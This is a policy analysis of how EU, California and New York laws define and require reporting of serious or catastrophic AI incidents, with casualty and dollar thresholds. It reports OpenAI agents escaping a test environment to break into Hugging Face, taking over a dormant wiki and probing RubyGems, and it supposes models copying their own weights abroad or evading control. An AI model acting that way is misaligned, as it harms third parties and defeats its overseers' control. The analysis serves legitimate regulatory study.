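The Act's definition of a serious incident fits less well when thieves copy a model's weights. No system has malfunctioned and nobody has been hurt yet, but the thieves can now run the model without its safeguards.

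The Act is hardest to apply to internal tests. A model tested with access to software tools may well count as an AI system, because the Act defines that term broadly. But the definition of "general-purpose AI model" in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could therefore argue that Article 55 does not apply to an unreleased model, whatever it does during a test.

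In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

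The Code of Practice deals with the mismatch by giving signatories separate reporting rules for models. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the deadlines, including one for cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not mention.

| Event | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
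| Cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission published a reporting template for models on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the Code. Under the Code, a report gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the root cause, and what the developer has done or recommends that the AI Office do. The Commission also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This removes one reason not to report.

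The Code cannot amend the Act, however, so developers that have not signed it have no fixed deadline, only the duty to avoid undue delay. The authorities' response is also less certain than under Article 73. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act explicitly requires authorities to act after serious incidents with high-risk systems, but lets the Commission decide whether to act on models.

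Some events are hard to classify even with the Code. In the spring of 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a chat forum. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found no obvious fit in Article 3(49), since nobody died, infrastructure kept running, and the takeover of a dormant wiki falls far short of serious harm to property. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, reached a similar view of the Code, which sets deadlines but none for this kind of event.

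Hennis believed, probably mistakenly, that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident anyway. A Commission spokesperson did say it had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in, not the wiki incident. OpenAI had not reported a third incident either, in which, according to security researchers, its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems and tried to exploit a flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly.

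### Whether one death is too low a line

The draft guidance describes Article 73 as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns, and this is the best argument for a low threshold. For example, software that ranks emergency patients might underrate chest pain in women. The resulting deaths would occur one at a time, in different hospitals, and each would look like bad luck. An authority that received a report of each death might notice the pattern by the fourth or fifth. A rule that counted only incidents with more than 50 victims would not require anyone to report these deaths.

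A one-person threshold is also simple to apply, because nobody has to decide whether two accidents are one incident, or whether the 51st victim's injuries are serious enough to bring the total above 50.

The main argument against removing the severity threshold is that authorities would receive too many reports. In the invented country described earlier, false alarms far outnumbered real cases once the threshold was gone. Article 73 would add to the burden of each report, because an authority has only seven days to respond.

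Vague terms make this worse because they can lead companies to report too much or too little, and officials would struggle to prove either choice wrong. Latham & Watkins gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of turnover, so a cautious company may report every outage that could pass for a "disruption in social and economic activities". A company more worried about publicity may decide that almost no incident is serious.

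The low threshold still seems right for high-risk systems, because the Act limits the kinds of product involved and one failure often reveals something about every other copy. The case for it is weaker for general-purpose models. When a model has hundreds of millions of users, some will die or be hospitalized after a conversation with it, and most of those cases will reveal little about whether the model could help with a biological attack. The Code sets the same ten-day deadline for reporting one death after a chatbot conversation as for a thousand deaths in an attack, so the AI Office would have to pick out the urgent reports.

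Regulators have little experience from which to predict how many reports would arrive. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). For models, the AI Office's problem so far seems to be too few reports rather than too many. In November 2026, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

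## Casualty counts

The laws of California, New York and Illinois count deaths and serious injuries equally toward a combined severity threshold of "more than 50" people. A nerve-agent attack that kills 51 people passes the threshold, and so does a cyberattack that derails a train and leaves 51 people with broken legs but kills no one.

There is good reason to count deaths and injuries together, because whether a badly hurt person lives depends partly on how far away the nearest surgeon is, which has nothing to do with what a model did. In 2016 a gunman at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando killed 49 people and wounded 53 more with gunfire. Counting only deaths would put that attack just under the current threshold, while the combined total of 102 exceeds even the "more than 100" in California's earlier draft.

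The laws do not require victims to live in the state. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, according to the New York State Senate text, but that condition applies to the model, so 51 victims in Manila would seem to count. The laws also set no time limit for counting victims, so later deaths can change the total. The March 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, had killed 50 people by the end of that month, and a 51st victim died of his wounds in May. American aviation investigators avoid this problem by counting only deaths within 30 days of an accident. A 30-day limit would miss most of the cancers caused by a radiological weapon, but without any limit the total could keep rising for decades.

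### What makes an injury serious

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act defines "serious injury", although both define "property" and "model weight". Both also use three different phrases for injury, as the text from AGORA shows for California. The severity threshold refers to "serious injury". A developer must report losing control of a model if this causes "bodily injury". If a critical safety incident could soon kill someone or cause "serious physical injury", the developer has 24 hours from learning this to tell the police or another suitable authority. Courts usually presume that different words in a statute have different meanings, so a "serious injury" must be worse than a "bodily injury", but the statutes don't specify how much worse.

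Other American laws do define serious injury, but their definitions differ. They can differ, for example, on whether to count a patient who breaks an arm, has it set by a doctor and goes home the same day, or one who inhales toxic gas, spends three nights being treated in hospital and recovers fully.

| Definition | Broken arm | Three nights in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Federal aviation accident rules | Serious | Serious |
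| California Penal Code, on battery | Serious | Probably serious |
| California Labor Code, on workplace accidents | Not serious | Serious |
| New York Insurance Law, on car accidents | Serious | Usually not serious |
| Federal criminal code, on tampering with products | Depends on the pain and any lasting loss of function | Serious only with a substantial risk of death, extreme pain or lasting harm |

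The aviation rules count most fractures as serious injuries, as well as any injury that requires a hospital stay of more than 48 hours beginning within a week of the accident. New York's insurance law also counts fractures, but it generally counts a temporary injury only if the victim cannot carry on ordinary daily life for 90 of the following 180 days. If a gas attack put 60 people in hospital for three nights each and they all recovered, there would be 60 serious injuries under the aviation rules and probably none under the insurance law.

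The casualty count for an attack can depend heavily on which injuries are considered serious, as it does for the Aum Shinrikyo cult's release of the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. By early counts, 12 people died, 54 were severely or critically ill, and roughly 1,000 were moderately ill, many of them with impaired vision. More than 5,000 people sought treatment. The dead and the severely or critically ill total at most 66, which is over 50 but under 100. If the moderately ill also had serious injuries, the total is above 1,000.

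It is even harder to say whether psychological injury counts. A lawyer for the victims could point out that legislators wrote "serious *physical* injury" in the 24-hour rule but left out "physical" in the threshold, so they presumably meant the threshold to cover more. The developer's lawyer would answer that the phrase appears beside "death", which suggests harm to the body. The developer's reading seems slightly more likely to win. By contrast, the EU's draft guidance lists serious psychological disease, and the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), a public list of the emergencies that Britain prepares for, includes mental health impacts among casualties.

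Counting lasting trauma as an injury would make the casualty threshold much easier to reach, because many attacks leave more people traumatized than wounded. Suppose a model acting without human oversight extorted money from thousands of people by threatening their children. If 51 of the victims developed post-traumatic stress disorder, the case could meet the definition of catastrophic risk even if no one was physically injured.

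New York may be able to settle some of this without new legislation, because its act includes a section on rulemaking. A rule like the one in aviation would be the easiest to apply, since hospitals know within days whom they admitted and which bones were broken. It would still be imperfect, because a crowded hospital sends home patients whom an emptier one would keep.

### How often disasters pass 50 or 100

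The main international record of disasters is EM-DAT, a database at the University of Louvain in Belgium. It includes natural disasters and industrial, transport and other accidents that meet at least one of four conditions: ten deaths, 100 people affected, a declared state of emergency, or a call for international help. The Global Terrorism Database, built by researchers at the University of Maryland, has no minimum number of casualties. To be included, an act must be intentional, involve violence or the threat of it, and be committed by someone other than a state.

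Any accident that kills more than 50 people therefore qualifies for EM-DAT. An accident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody might not qualify, even though it would meet SB 53's casualty threshold. Both databases also record injuries without consistently separating serious ones from minor ones. They are much better evidence of how often events kill 50 people than of how often events kill *or seriously injure* 50.

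In the United States, at least nine sudden disasters of human origin killed more than 50 people from 2001 to 2025.

| Event | Deaths |
|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 |
| Crash of American Airlines Flight 587, New York, 2001 | 265 |
| Station nightclub fire, Rhode Island, 2003 | 100 |
| Las Vegas shooting, 2017 | 60 |
| Camp Fire, California, 2018 | 85 |
| Collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, 2021 | 98 |
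| Migrants trapped in a truck trailer, San Antonio, 2022 | 53 |
| Maui wildfire, 2023 | 102 |
| Midair collision over the Potomac River, 2025 | 67 |

The nine events average about one every three years. Only three killed more than 100 people, or about one every eight years. The Station fire killed exactly 100, which meets the threshold in New York's 2025 text but not the one in California's draft. Calling the two wildfires human in origin is debatable, since power lines started them but drought and wind made them deadly.

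Natural disasters exceed the threshold more often. In 2021 alone, a winter storm in Texas, a heat wave in the Northwest, Hurricane Ida and a December tornado outbreak each killed more than 50 Americans. These deaths clearly had natural causes, so they are unlikely to be attributed to an AI model. Disease outbreaks are harder to attribute because they can be natural, accidental or deliberate, and it may take months to find out which.

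From 2019 to 2025, ten civil airliner disasters worldwide each killed more than 50 people, counting one plane that Iran's military shot down, and five of the ten killed more than 100. The number of deadly terrorist attacks varies far more from year to year. The U.S. State Department, using data from the Maryland researchers, counted two attacks that each killed more than 100 people in 2013 and 20 in 2014, when the Islamic State and Boko Haram were seizing territory.

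Adding serious injuries raises all of these figures, probably by a lot. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing killed three people and injured more than 260, some of whom lost legs. It belongs in the combined count, although it killed far too few people to be on a list of the deadliest attacks.

### Most events are small and most deaths are not

Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 tripled the number of American disasters above it and doubled the number of airliner disasters. The counts rose because many kinds of harm have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which small events are common and large ones are rare but account for much of the total.

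In 2013, the statisticians Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard analyzed 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They found that the death tolls of attacks that killed at least about ten people followed a power law with an exponent of roughly 2.4, so the chance of an attack killing at least *x* people is inversely proportional to *x* to the power of 1.4. Attacks that kill at least twice as many people are therefore about 2.6 times less frequent.

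The same exponent gives the share of deaths that come from the largest attacks, if one assumes that the pattern holds all the way up:

| Attacks that kill more than | Share of all attacks above 50 deaths | Share of the deaths in those attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 38% | 76% |
| 500 | 4% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.5% | 30% |

Half of the attacks above the threshold kill fewer than about 82 people, but the average is 175 because a few very large attacks raise it. Fewer than one in ten of these attacks account for half the deaths. The September 11 attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest event in the data, but Clauset and Woodard estimated an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack that size over those four decades.

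These numbers can also be used to estimate the effect of counting injuries, for which data are missing. If an attack seriously injures two people for every one it kills, 17 deaths bring the total to 51. Attacks that kill at least 17 people are nearly five times as common as attacks that kill at least 51. The two-to-one ratio is an assumption, and bombs, fires and plane crashes have very different ratios, but including injuries could easily change the number of qualifying attacks more than the choice between thresholds of 50 and 100.

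Deaths from natural disasters can be even more concentrated in a few events. EM-DAT recorded 399 disasters in 2023, which killed about 86,000 people, and one earthquake in Turkey and Syria caused about two-thirds of those deaths. There have been too few cases of harm from AI to know whether it will follow a similar pattern. But these laws address engineered pandemics, among other harms, and a disease that spreads from person to person could have many more than a few hundred victims.

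SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat all harms above their casualty threshold alike. A model that helps a poisoner kill 51 people poses a "catastrophic risk", and so does a model that helps someone start a pandemic that kills five million, nearly 100,000 times as many. In New York, the maximum penalty for failing to report either event is the same. The amount depends on the severity of the *violation*, so a court could presumably impose a smaller penalty for the poisoning, but it could not exceed the maximum for the pandemic.

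Both laws let developers make finer distinctions by using "multiple-tiered thresholds" in their safety plans for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company can, but need not, set stricter safeguards for a model that might help cause a pandemic than for one that might help with a local poisoning.

### Grades of harm

British officials use grades. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) scores the impact of each possible emergency from 1 to 5, and gives these example figures for people:

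| Impact score | Label | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 |
| 2 | Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 |
| 3 | Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 |
| 4 | Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 |
| 5 | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 |

Each band's upper limit is roughly five times that of the band below, which suits heavy-tailed harm. Some casualty bands overlap slightly, so 17 or 18 casualties could score either 1 or 2. On the British register's scale, 51 deaths and 101 deaths both score 3, so California's move from one threshold to the other would not have changed the score. American legislators call both tolls catastrophic, whereas the register applies that word only to more than 1,000 deaths.

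The latest edition seems to keep these figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a "moderate" rating for a destructive cyberattack on water infrastructure, with up to 200 deaths and 400 casualties. The score also depends on factors other than deaths. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials raised the separate risk of a water infrastructure failure to "catastrophic" after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services.

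Another British scale comes from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises organizations on guarding against terrorism and spying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of a safety argument that Google DeepMind published, reports that NPSA's "severe" level means 101 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. NPSA's *Role-based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* (2023), on threats from an organization's own staff, recommends scoring impact from 1 to 5 but leaves each organization to decide what the scores mean.

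All the numerical scales imply a ratio between deaths and injuries. California counts one serious injury the same as one death. In the risk register, the upper limits equate one death with about two casualties, and the "severe" level equates it with roughly ten. The comparison is loose because a British casualty need not be seriously injured, but it suggests that anyone who wants a threshold to include lesser injuries or trauma should give them a lower weight or a separate, higher threshold.

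A graded scale has drawbacks. Five levels create four boundaries to dispute instead of one, and the first casualty figures after a disaster are often wrong. The top level is also open-ended, so 1,001 deaths and five million deaths get the same score in the British register. And the grades have no effect unless a law attaches a requirement to each of them, such as a faster report or an outside investigation at level 4. But with those requirements in place, a miscount at one boundary would change how much a developer has to do, whereas under a single threshold of more than 50 victims, a miscount can decide whether the developer has to do anything.

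### Whether the line should be low or high

The main argument for a low threshold is earlier warning. If harm from AI followed the terrorism curve, events with more than 50 deaths would occur 2.6 times as often as events with more than 100, so officials could expect to see the first one much sooner. But events with more than ten deaths would occur nearly ten times as often as those with more than 50, so the same argument supports a threshold well below 50, at least for reporting.

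Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also give reasons to set a low casualty threshold. They recommend leaving a margin of safety because risk estimates are uncertain and safeguards can fail, and they prefer to "err on the side of safety" when data are scarce. They warn that a narrow focus on extreme misuse draws attention away from present hazards such as large-scale discrimination. A lower casualty threshold would not help much with discrimination, which can ruin thousands of lives without physically injuring anyone.

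New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons less than four weeks after the Christchurch attack, whose death toll then stood at 50. A comparable attack with help from a frontier model would probably bring demands for new AI laws within days, and legislators would do better with a developer's report than with rumors. They would already know about the attack, but the report would explain what the model did. That explanation would be just as useful after an attack with five victims.

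The argument for a high casualty threshold is that officials and safety teams have limited attention. A company that must plan for every way its model could hurt 51 people may spend months on local poisonings and too little time on pandemics, where most of the expected deaths may be. A threshold of 1,000 would keep the company focused on the largest harms. This argument is stronger for safety plans than for incident reports, because the conduct clause already excludes most ordinary accidents from the reports.

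Google DeepMind has suggested a different way to set the threshold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* quotes the company as writing that any harm that happens regularly is not severe. For example, a self-driving car crash would not qualify because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes. This test usefully accounts for base rates, and it would set a higher threshold because airliner disasters with more than 50 deaths happen about three times every two years. But if poisoners began to kill 60 people every year with a model's help, the test would, oddly, stop counting the attacks as severe because they had become regular.

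The choice between 50 and 100 probably matters very little for safety plans. Raman and colleagues point out that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes tend to give "a very broad plausible range" rather than a clear line. A developer that tests whether its model could help someone make a pathogen might conclude that an attack would kill anywhere from ten people to 100,000. Nobody can forecast precisely enough to say that it would kill more than 50 people but not more than 100. The difference matters after an event, when victims can be counted, and most of all under a liability shield like the one in SB 3444.

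## Dollar thresholds

A disaster that injures nobody can still count as catastrophic under the state laws if it does more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". This is nearly the only threshold for property damage. If a frontier model escapes its developer's control and wrecks $900 million of equipment but hurts no one, the developer probably has nothing to report, unless the model also deceived its developer to escape. The July 2025 draft of SB 53, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized it, would have required a report for any property damage from a loss of control, but legislators later removed that requirement.

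### From "damage" to "property"

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set its threshold at $500 million "of damage" but did not define "damage". The same passage used "property damage" a few lines later, so "damage" alone presumably covered other losses too, such as the income a hospital loses while hackers keep its computers offline.

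The New York State Senate's text of the first RAISE Act doubled the amount to $1 billion and counted damages to "rights in money or property". The July draft of SB 53 used nearly the same phrase. A supplier's claim to payment is a right in money, so unpaid bills from customers bankrupted by an attack might have counted as damages.

Legislators in both states then dropped "rights in money". SB 53, in AGORA's copy, and the amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's, define property as "tangible or intangible property". A patent is therefore property, and so is a bank balance, but neither law explains what it means to damage one. The likely readings are:

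| Loss | Does it count as "damage to, or loss of, property"? |
|---|---|
| Destroyed equipment | Yes |
| Stolen money or cryptocurrency | Almost certainly |
| Erased or corrupted data | Probably, though its value is hard to establish |
| Copied data | Unclear, because the owner still has it |
| Cost of repairing computers and restoring files | Probably, as a measure of the damage |
| Cost of investigators, lawyers and overtime | Probably not |
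| Lost business | Probably not, but arguable |
| Fall in share prices | No |

Copied data could matter a good deal to developers. A frontier model could copy its own weights to a server abroad. Those weights may have cost more than $1 billion to produce, and they are worth less once someone else has them. Because the developer would still have its own copy, a court would have to decide whether it had lost any property.

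Lost business matters most because it is often the largest part of the financial loss. A lawyer who wanted to count it toward SB 53's dollar threshold could start with another part of California's Business and Professions Code, the code that contains most of SB 53. That part classifies the goodwill of a business as property and defines goodwill as the expectation that customers will keep coming. SB 53 also directs courts to construe the act liberally.

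The case against is probably stronger. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak sue in negligence for income they lost when their customers moved away, because those losses were "purely economic". The court was not interpreting a definition of property, but it did distinguish lost income from property damage. Legislators also considered a broader phrase in July 2025 and replaced it. A factory that reopens after a month has usually kept most of its goodwill, even if it never recovers the month's sales.

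### Why a fall in share prices does not count

Both enacted laws have a clause that keeps any "loss of value of equity" out of the count of property damage. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act had no such clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the clause among the changes legislators made to SB 53 to address opponents' concerns.

Without the exclusion for lost share value, incidents that did much less damage could meet the threshold. CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in July 2024, lost about $25 billion of market value in under two weeks. An autonomous cyberattack that did $20 million of damage to a large company's servers could easily reduce its market value by $1 billion the same day. Including lost share value would also count some damage twice, since the fall in a company's shares after its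 factory is wrecked partly reflects the loss of the factory.

The exclusion covers a loss of *value*, so it seems not to cover theft. If a model stole $2 billion of shares from brokerage accounts, the owners would have lost the shares themselves. The exclusion also applies only to equity, so if a rogue trading model set off a crash, losses on bonds and cryptocurrencies could arguably count while losses on shares would not. A lawyer might argue for a broad reading of the whole phrase, because legislators would not have needed to exclude equity unless they thought a fall in value was otherwise a form of damage. That argument is reasonable, but legislators often exclude things just to be safe, and these legislators were trying to reassure companies.

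### NotPetya, CrowdStrike and Jaguar Land Rover

None of the following losses involved a frontier model, so none would have met the conduct clause, but they are still a good test of the dollar threshold.

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian software firm to companies around the world and made the data on their computers unreadable. Five weeks later, Fortune (2017) reported that Cyence, a firm that measures cyber risk for insurers, estimated the total economic costs at $850 million, which is below today's threshold. The White House later estimated $10 billion. A developer would have to decide whether to report by either state's deadline using even rougher figures than Cyence's. Both laws let developers amend a report, so a cautious company would file first and correct the figure later.

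Lost sales made up more than half of the losses at the drug company Merck, one of the largest victims. According to Merck's *2017 Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, the attack cost it about $260 million in sales that year. It also recorded $285 million in manufacturing and clean-up expenses, after about $45 million in insurance payments. Merck lost another $150 million in sales in 2018. Before insurance, its losses totaled $740 million, including $410 million in lost sales. The rest included both repairs and the cost of running factories inefficiently, and the company expected no significant loss in the value of its inventories. The shipping company Maersk attributed its loss of $200 million to $300 million to "significant business interruption", as Security Affairs reports. NotPetya may have done $1 billion of property damage across all its victims, but the published figures don't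 establish that it did.

The CrowdStrike outage is a clearer case because it cost more than five times the threshold but, on a strict reading, did almost no damage to property. The computers worked again once staff had deleted a bad file. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated a direct loss of $5.4 billion to the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix sells insurance against outages and may benefit from a high estimate, but it also left out all smaller companies, so the true total was probably higher. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* describes the $5.4 billion as lost revenue and increased expenses. Delta Air Lines, for example, reported about $380 million of lost revenue and $170 million of added costs, much of it for stranded passengers and crews.

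A cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025 stopped production for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body, estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion. The "vast majority" came from lost manufacturing output at the company and its suppliers, according to the Centre's finding, quoted by DW. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* (2025) reports that the estimate could rise if the hackers had significantly affected operational technology, the systems that control machinery. The £1.9 billion therefore seems to include little physical damage. *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), from the NFDA, a car dealers' association, puts fixed costs and missed profits at about £108 million a week.

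A theft gives the opposite result. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Nearly all of the loss was property, although the theft didn't shut down any factories or hospitals.

| Event | Published estimate | On a broad reading | On a strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Over $1 billion | Unclear |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Over $1 billion | Close to zero |
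| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.5 billion | Over $1 billion | Probably well under $1 billion |
| Bybit theft, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Over $1 billion | Over $1 billion |

Courts are more likely to adopt the strict reading. Under that reading, a theft from one cryptocurrency exchange oddly ranks above an outage that disrupted a quarter of America's 500 largest companies.

### How often losses pass $1 billion

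The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration counted 403 American weather and climate disasters from 1980 to 2024 that each cost at least $1 billion after adjusting for inflation. That is an average of nine a year, rising to 23 a year from 2020 to 2024. Human-made disasters that killed more than 50 Americans happened about once every three years. Disasters therefore pass the two thresholds at very different rates. The agency's costs include some business interruption, however, so fewer of its disasters would pass the dollar threshold on property damage alone.

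The damage from an ordinary hack falls far below the $1 billion threshold. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) put the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, so an incident would have to cost about 200 times as much to reach the threshold. The AI-enabled breaches in the study cost $6 million on average, which is still less than 1% of the threshold.

Judging by insurers' records, very large technology losses seem rare, but those records include only what insurers pay. Cybersecurity Dive reports an estimate that the CrowdStrike outage caused $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses, which could make it the worst single loss in 20 years of cyber insurance. Parametrix calculated that insurance covers only 10% to 20% of such losses, so an event with $150 million in claims may have cost $1 billion in total.

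At least five technology events in 2024 and 2025 each passed $1 billion, counting every kind of economic cost. They include the CrowdStrike, Jaguar Land Rover and Bybit events, and the hacks that shut down Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, and CDK Global, whose software runs car dealerships. On the strict reading, only Bybit clearly qualifies. Change Healthcare is the hardest to classify. Its owner, UnitedHealth, reported about $3.1 billion in costs for 2024, including roughly $2.2 billion for its direct response to the attack. Whether the attack qualifies depends on how much of that response a court would treat as repairing property.

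### A fixed figure in a world of rising prices

SB 1047's $500 million threshold would have risen every year from 2026 with California's consumer price index. The $1 billion threshold in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act is fixed until legislators change it, so inflation slowly lowers its real value.

Gordon (2025), in testimony to a Senate committee, broke down the growth in American losses from severe storms since 2008. General inflation added 2.2% a year, and building materials and labor added another 1.2%. If the combined rate of 3.4% continues, prices will rise by about 40% in ten years. A $1 billion threshold would then be worth about $716 million at 2025 prices in 2035, and half its original value by 2046. SB 1047's adjustment would not have corrected for the full increase, since construction costs have risen faster than consumer prices.

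Recent years have been worse than that. NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, cites $597 billion of natural catastrophe losses from 2017 through 2022, or $843 billion in 2024 prices. That is a 41% increase in much less than ten years.

Neither legislature decided that the threshold's real value should fall by 3.4% a year, though someone who thinks $1 billion is too high may welcome the decline. Under SB 3444, the Illinois bill to limit liability, the same decline would have gradually extended developers' protection to smaller disasters.

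### What $1 billion buys in Los Angeles and Nepal

The January 2025 wildfires in Los Angeles killed at least 30 people, destroyed over 16,000 structures and caused between $28 billion and $53.8 billion in property damage, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. That is roughly $1.7 million to $3.4 million per structure. The 2015 earthquakes in Nepal killed about 9,000 people and destroyed about 500,000 houses. Nepal's government put the damage to housing at about $3 billion, or $6,000 per house destroyed.

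At those rates, $1 billion in damage is 300 to 600 buildings in Los Angeles or about 170,000 houses in Nepal. A flood caused by a model could destroy 100,000 homes in a Nepali valley and stay under the property threshold, but it would very likely kill or seriously injure more than 50 people and so meet the casualty threshold. The low prices therefore matter mainly when people have enough warning to escape but lose their homes.

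An event that causes little suffering can also meet the threshold. A single rack of advanced AI chips can cost $3 million or more. If a model carried out a cyberattack on its own and burned out 350 racks in an empty data center, the loss would pass $1 billion and meet the legal definition of a catastrophe, though the owner might well be insured and nobody would have lost a home. The threshold measures the price of the destroyed property, which is only loosely related to how much people suffer from losing it.

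### Why count money at all

Dropping the dollar threshold and counting only casualties would be a mistake, because some of the worst damage to infrastructure kills few people. In March 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six workers. Maryland first expected a replacement to cost less than $2 billion, and later more than $4 billion. If a model had caused the collapse by taking over the ship's controls in an autonomous attack, a definition based only on casualties would not have covered it.

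The dollar value of property damage is a reasonable measure of the harm from losing a bridge, which is expensive to build. It can understate the harm when equipment costs little relative to what depends on it. If a model destroyed 50 large transformers that cost $10 million each and take two years to replace, the property damage would be $500 million, half the definition's threshold. Yet a large city could have unreliable power for months. On the strict reading, the economic losses from those months don't count, however large they are.

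Legislators could fix this by listing the losses they mean, as the Cyber Monitoring Centre does. Its list includes business interruption, data restoration, incident response, extortion and transfers of funds, and excludes fines, liability and the effects on individuals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks*.

Copying the whole list would probably go too far. The centre rated the Jaguar Land Rover attack 3 on a scale of 5, and most people would not call a month-long halt in car production a catastrophe, even though it was ruinous for some suppliers. SB 1047 limited its cyberattack clause to critical infrastructure. A similar limit would work here. Lost output would count toward the $1 billion when the victim is a power grid or a hospital network, but not when it is a carmaker.

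## Which models and which conduct count

An event can hurt thousands of people and cost billions of dollars without counting as catastrophic under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, because both laws also require a frontier model to have done one of three things. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, they are:

1. Giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
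2. Carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
3. Evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that amended RAISE, has the same list. Neither law defines "expert-level", "meaningful" or "evading".

### Expert-level help with a weapon

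"Expert-level" could describe each answer or the help as a whole. Suppose a novice asks a model 200 simple questions over a month, each of which any chemistry student could have answered. No single answer is expert-level, but together the answers may give the novice everything a hired chemist would have provided. Judging the whole exchange makes more sense, because the danger depends on what the novice can do at the end, though a developer would presumably prefer to grade each answer separately.

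If only the quality of the answers matters, the word no longer excludes much. In 2025, researchers led by the nonprofit SecureBio tested models on practical virology problems, and OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who answered questions in their own specialties. Today's models are considerably stronger. But "assistance" suggests getting a novice through months of laboratory work, which is different from answering test questions well.

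The word "weapon" also excludes some attacks that use chemicals. The truck bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 contained fertilizer and racing fuel, but it killed by blast rather than poisoning, so it was not a chemical weapon in the usual legal sense. The weapons clause would therefore not cover expert help from a frontier model with a similar bomb. It might apply if a saboteur used a model's advice to burst a chlorine tank beside a town. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats most toxic chemicals as weapons when someone intends to hurt people with them, and a court could well do the same.

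### A crime with nobody supervising

The weapons clause applies no matter how closely a person directs the model, but cyberattacks and the four crimes fall outside the definition if a human closely directs the model. The laws don't specify whose supervision counts, so the criminal's own seems to.

The clause therefore excludes the hacker described earlier, who directed every step of an attack on a hospital network. It very probably covers the attack if he only names the target and leaves the model to do the rest. The case is harder if the model takes 2,000 steps overnight and asks him to approve five of them. He may have made the five decisions that mattered, or he may have clicked "yes" without reading. A court would probably ask whether he understood what he was approving and could have stopped the attack. The developer has to decide whether to report the attack but can see only the clicks.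 SB 1047's final text would have settled this case more easily because it required only that human oversight be "limited".

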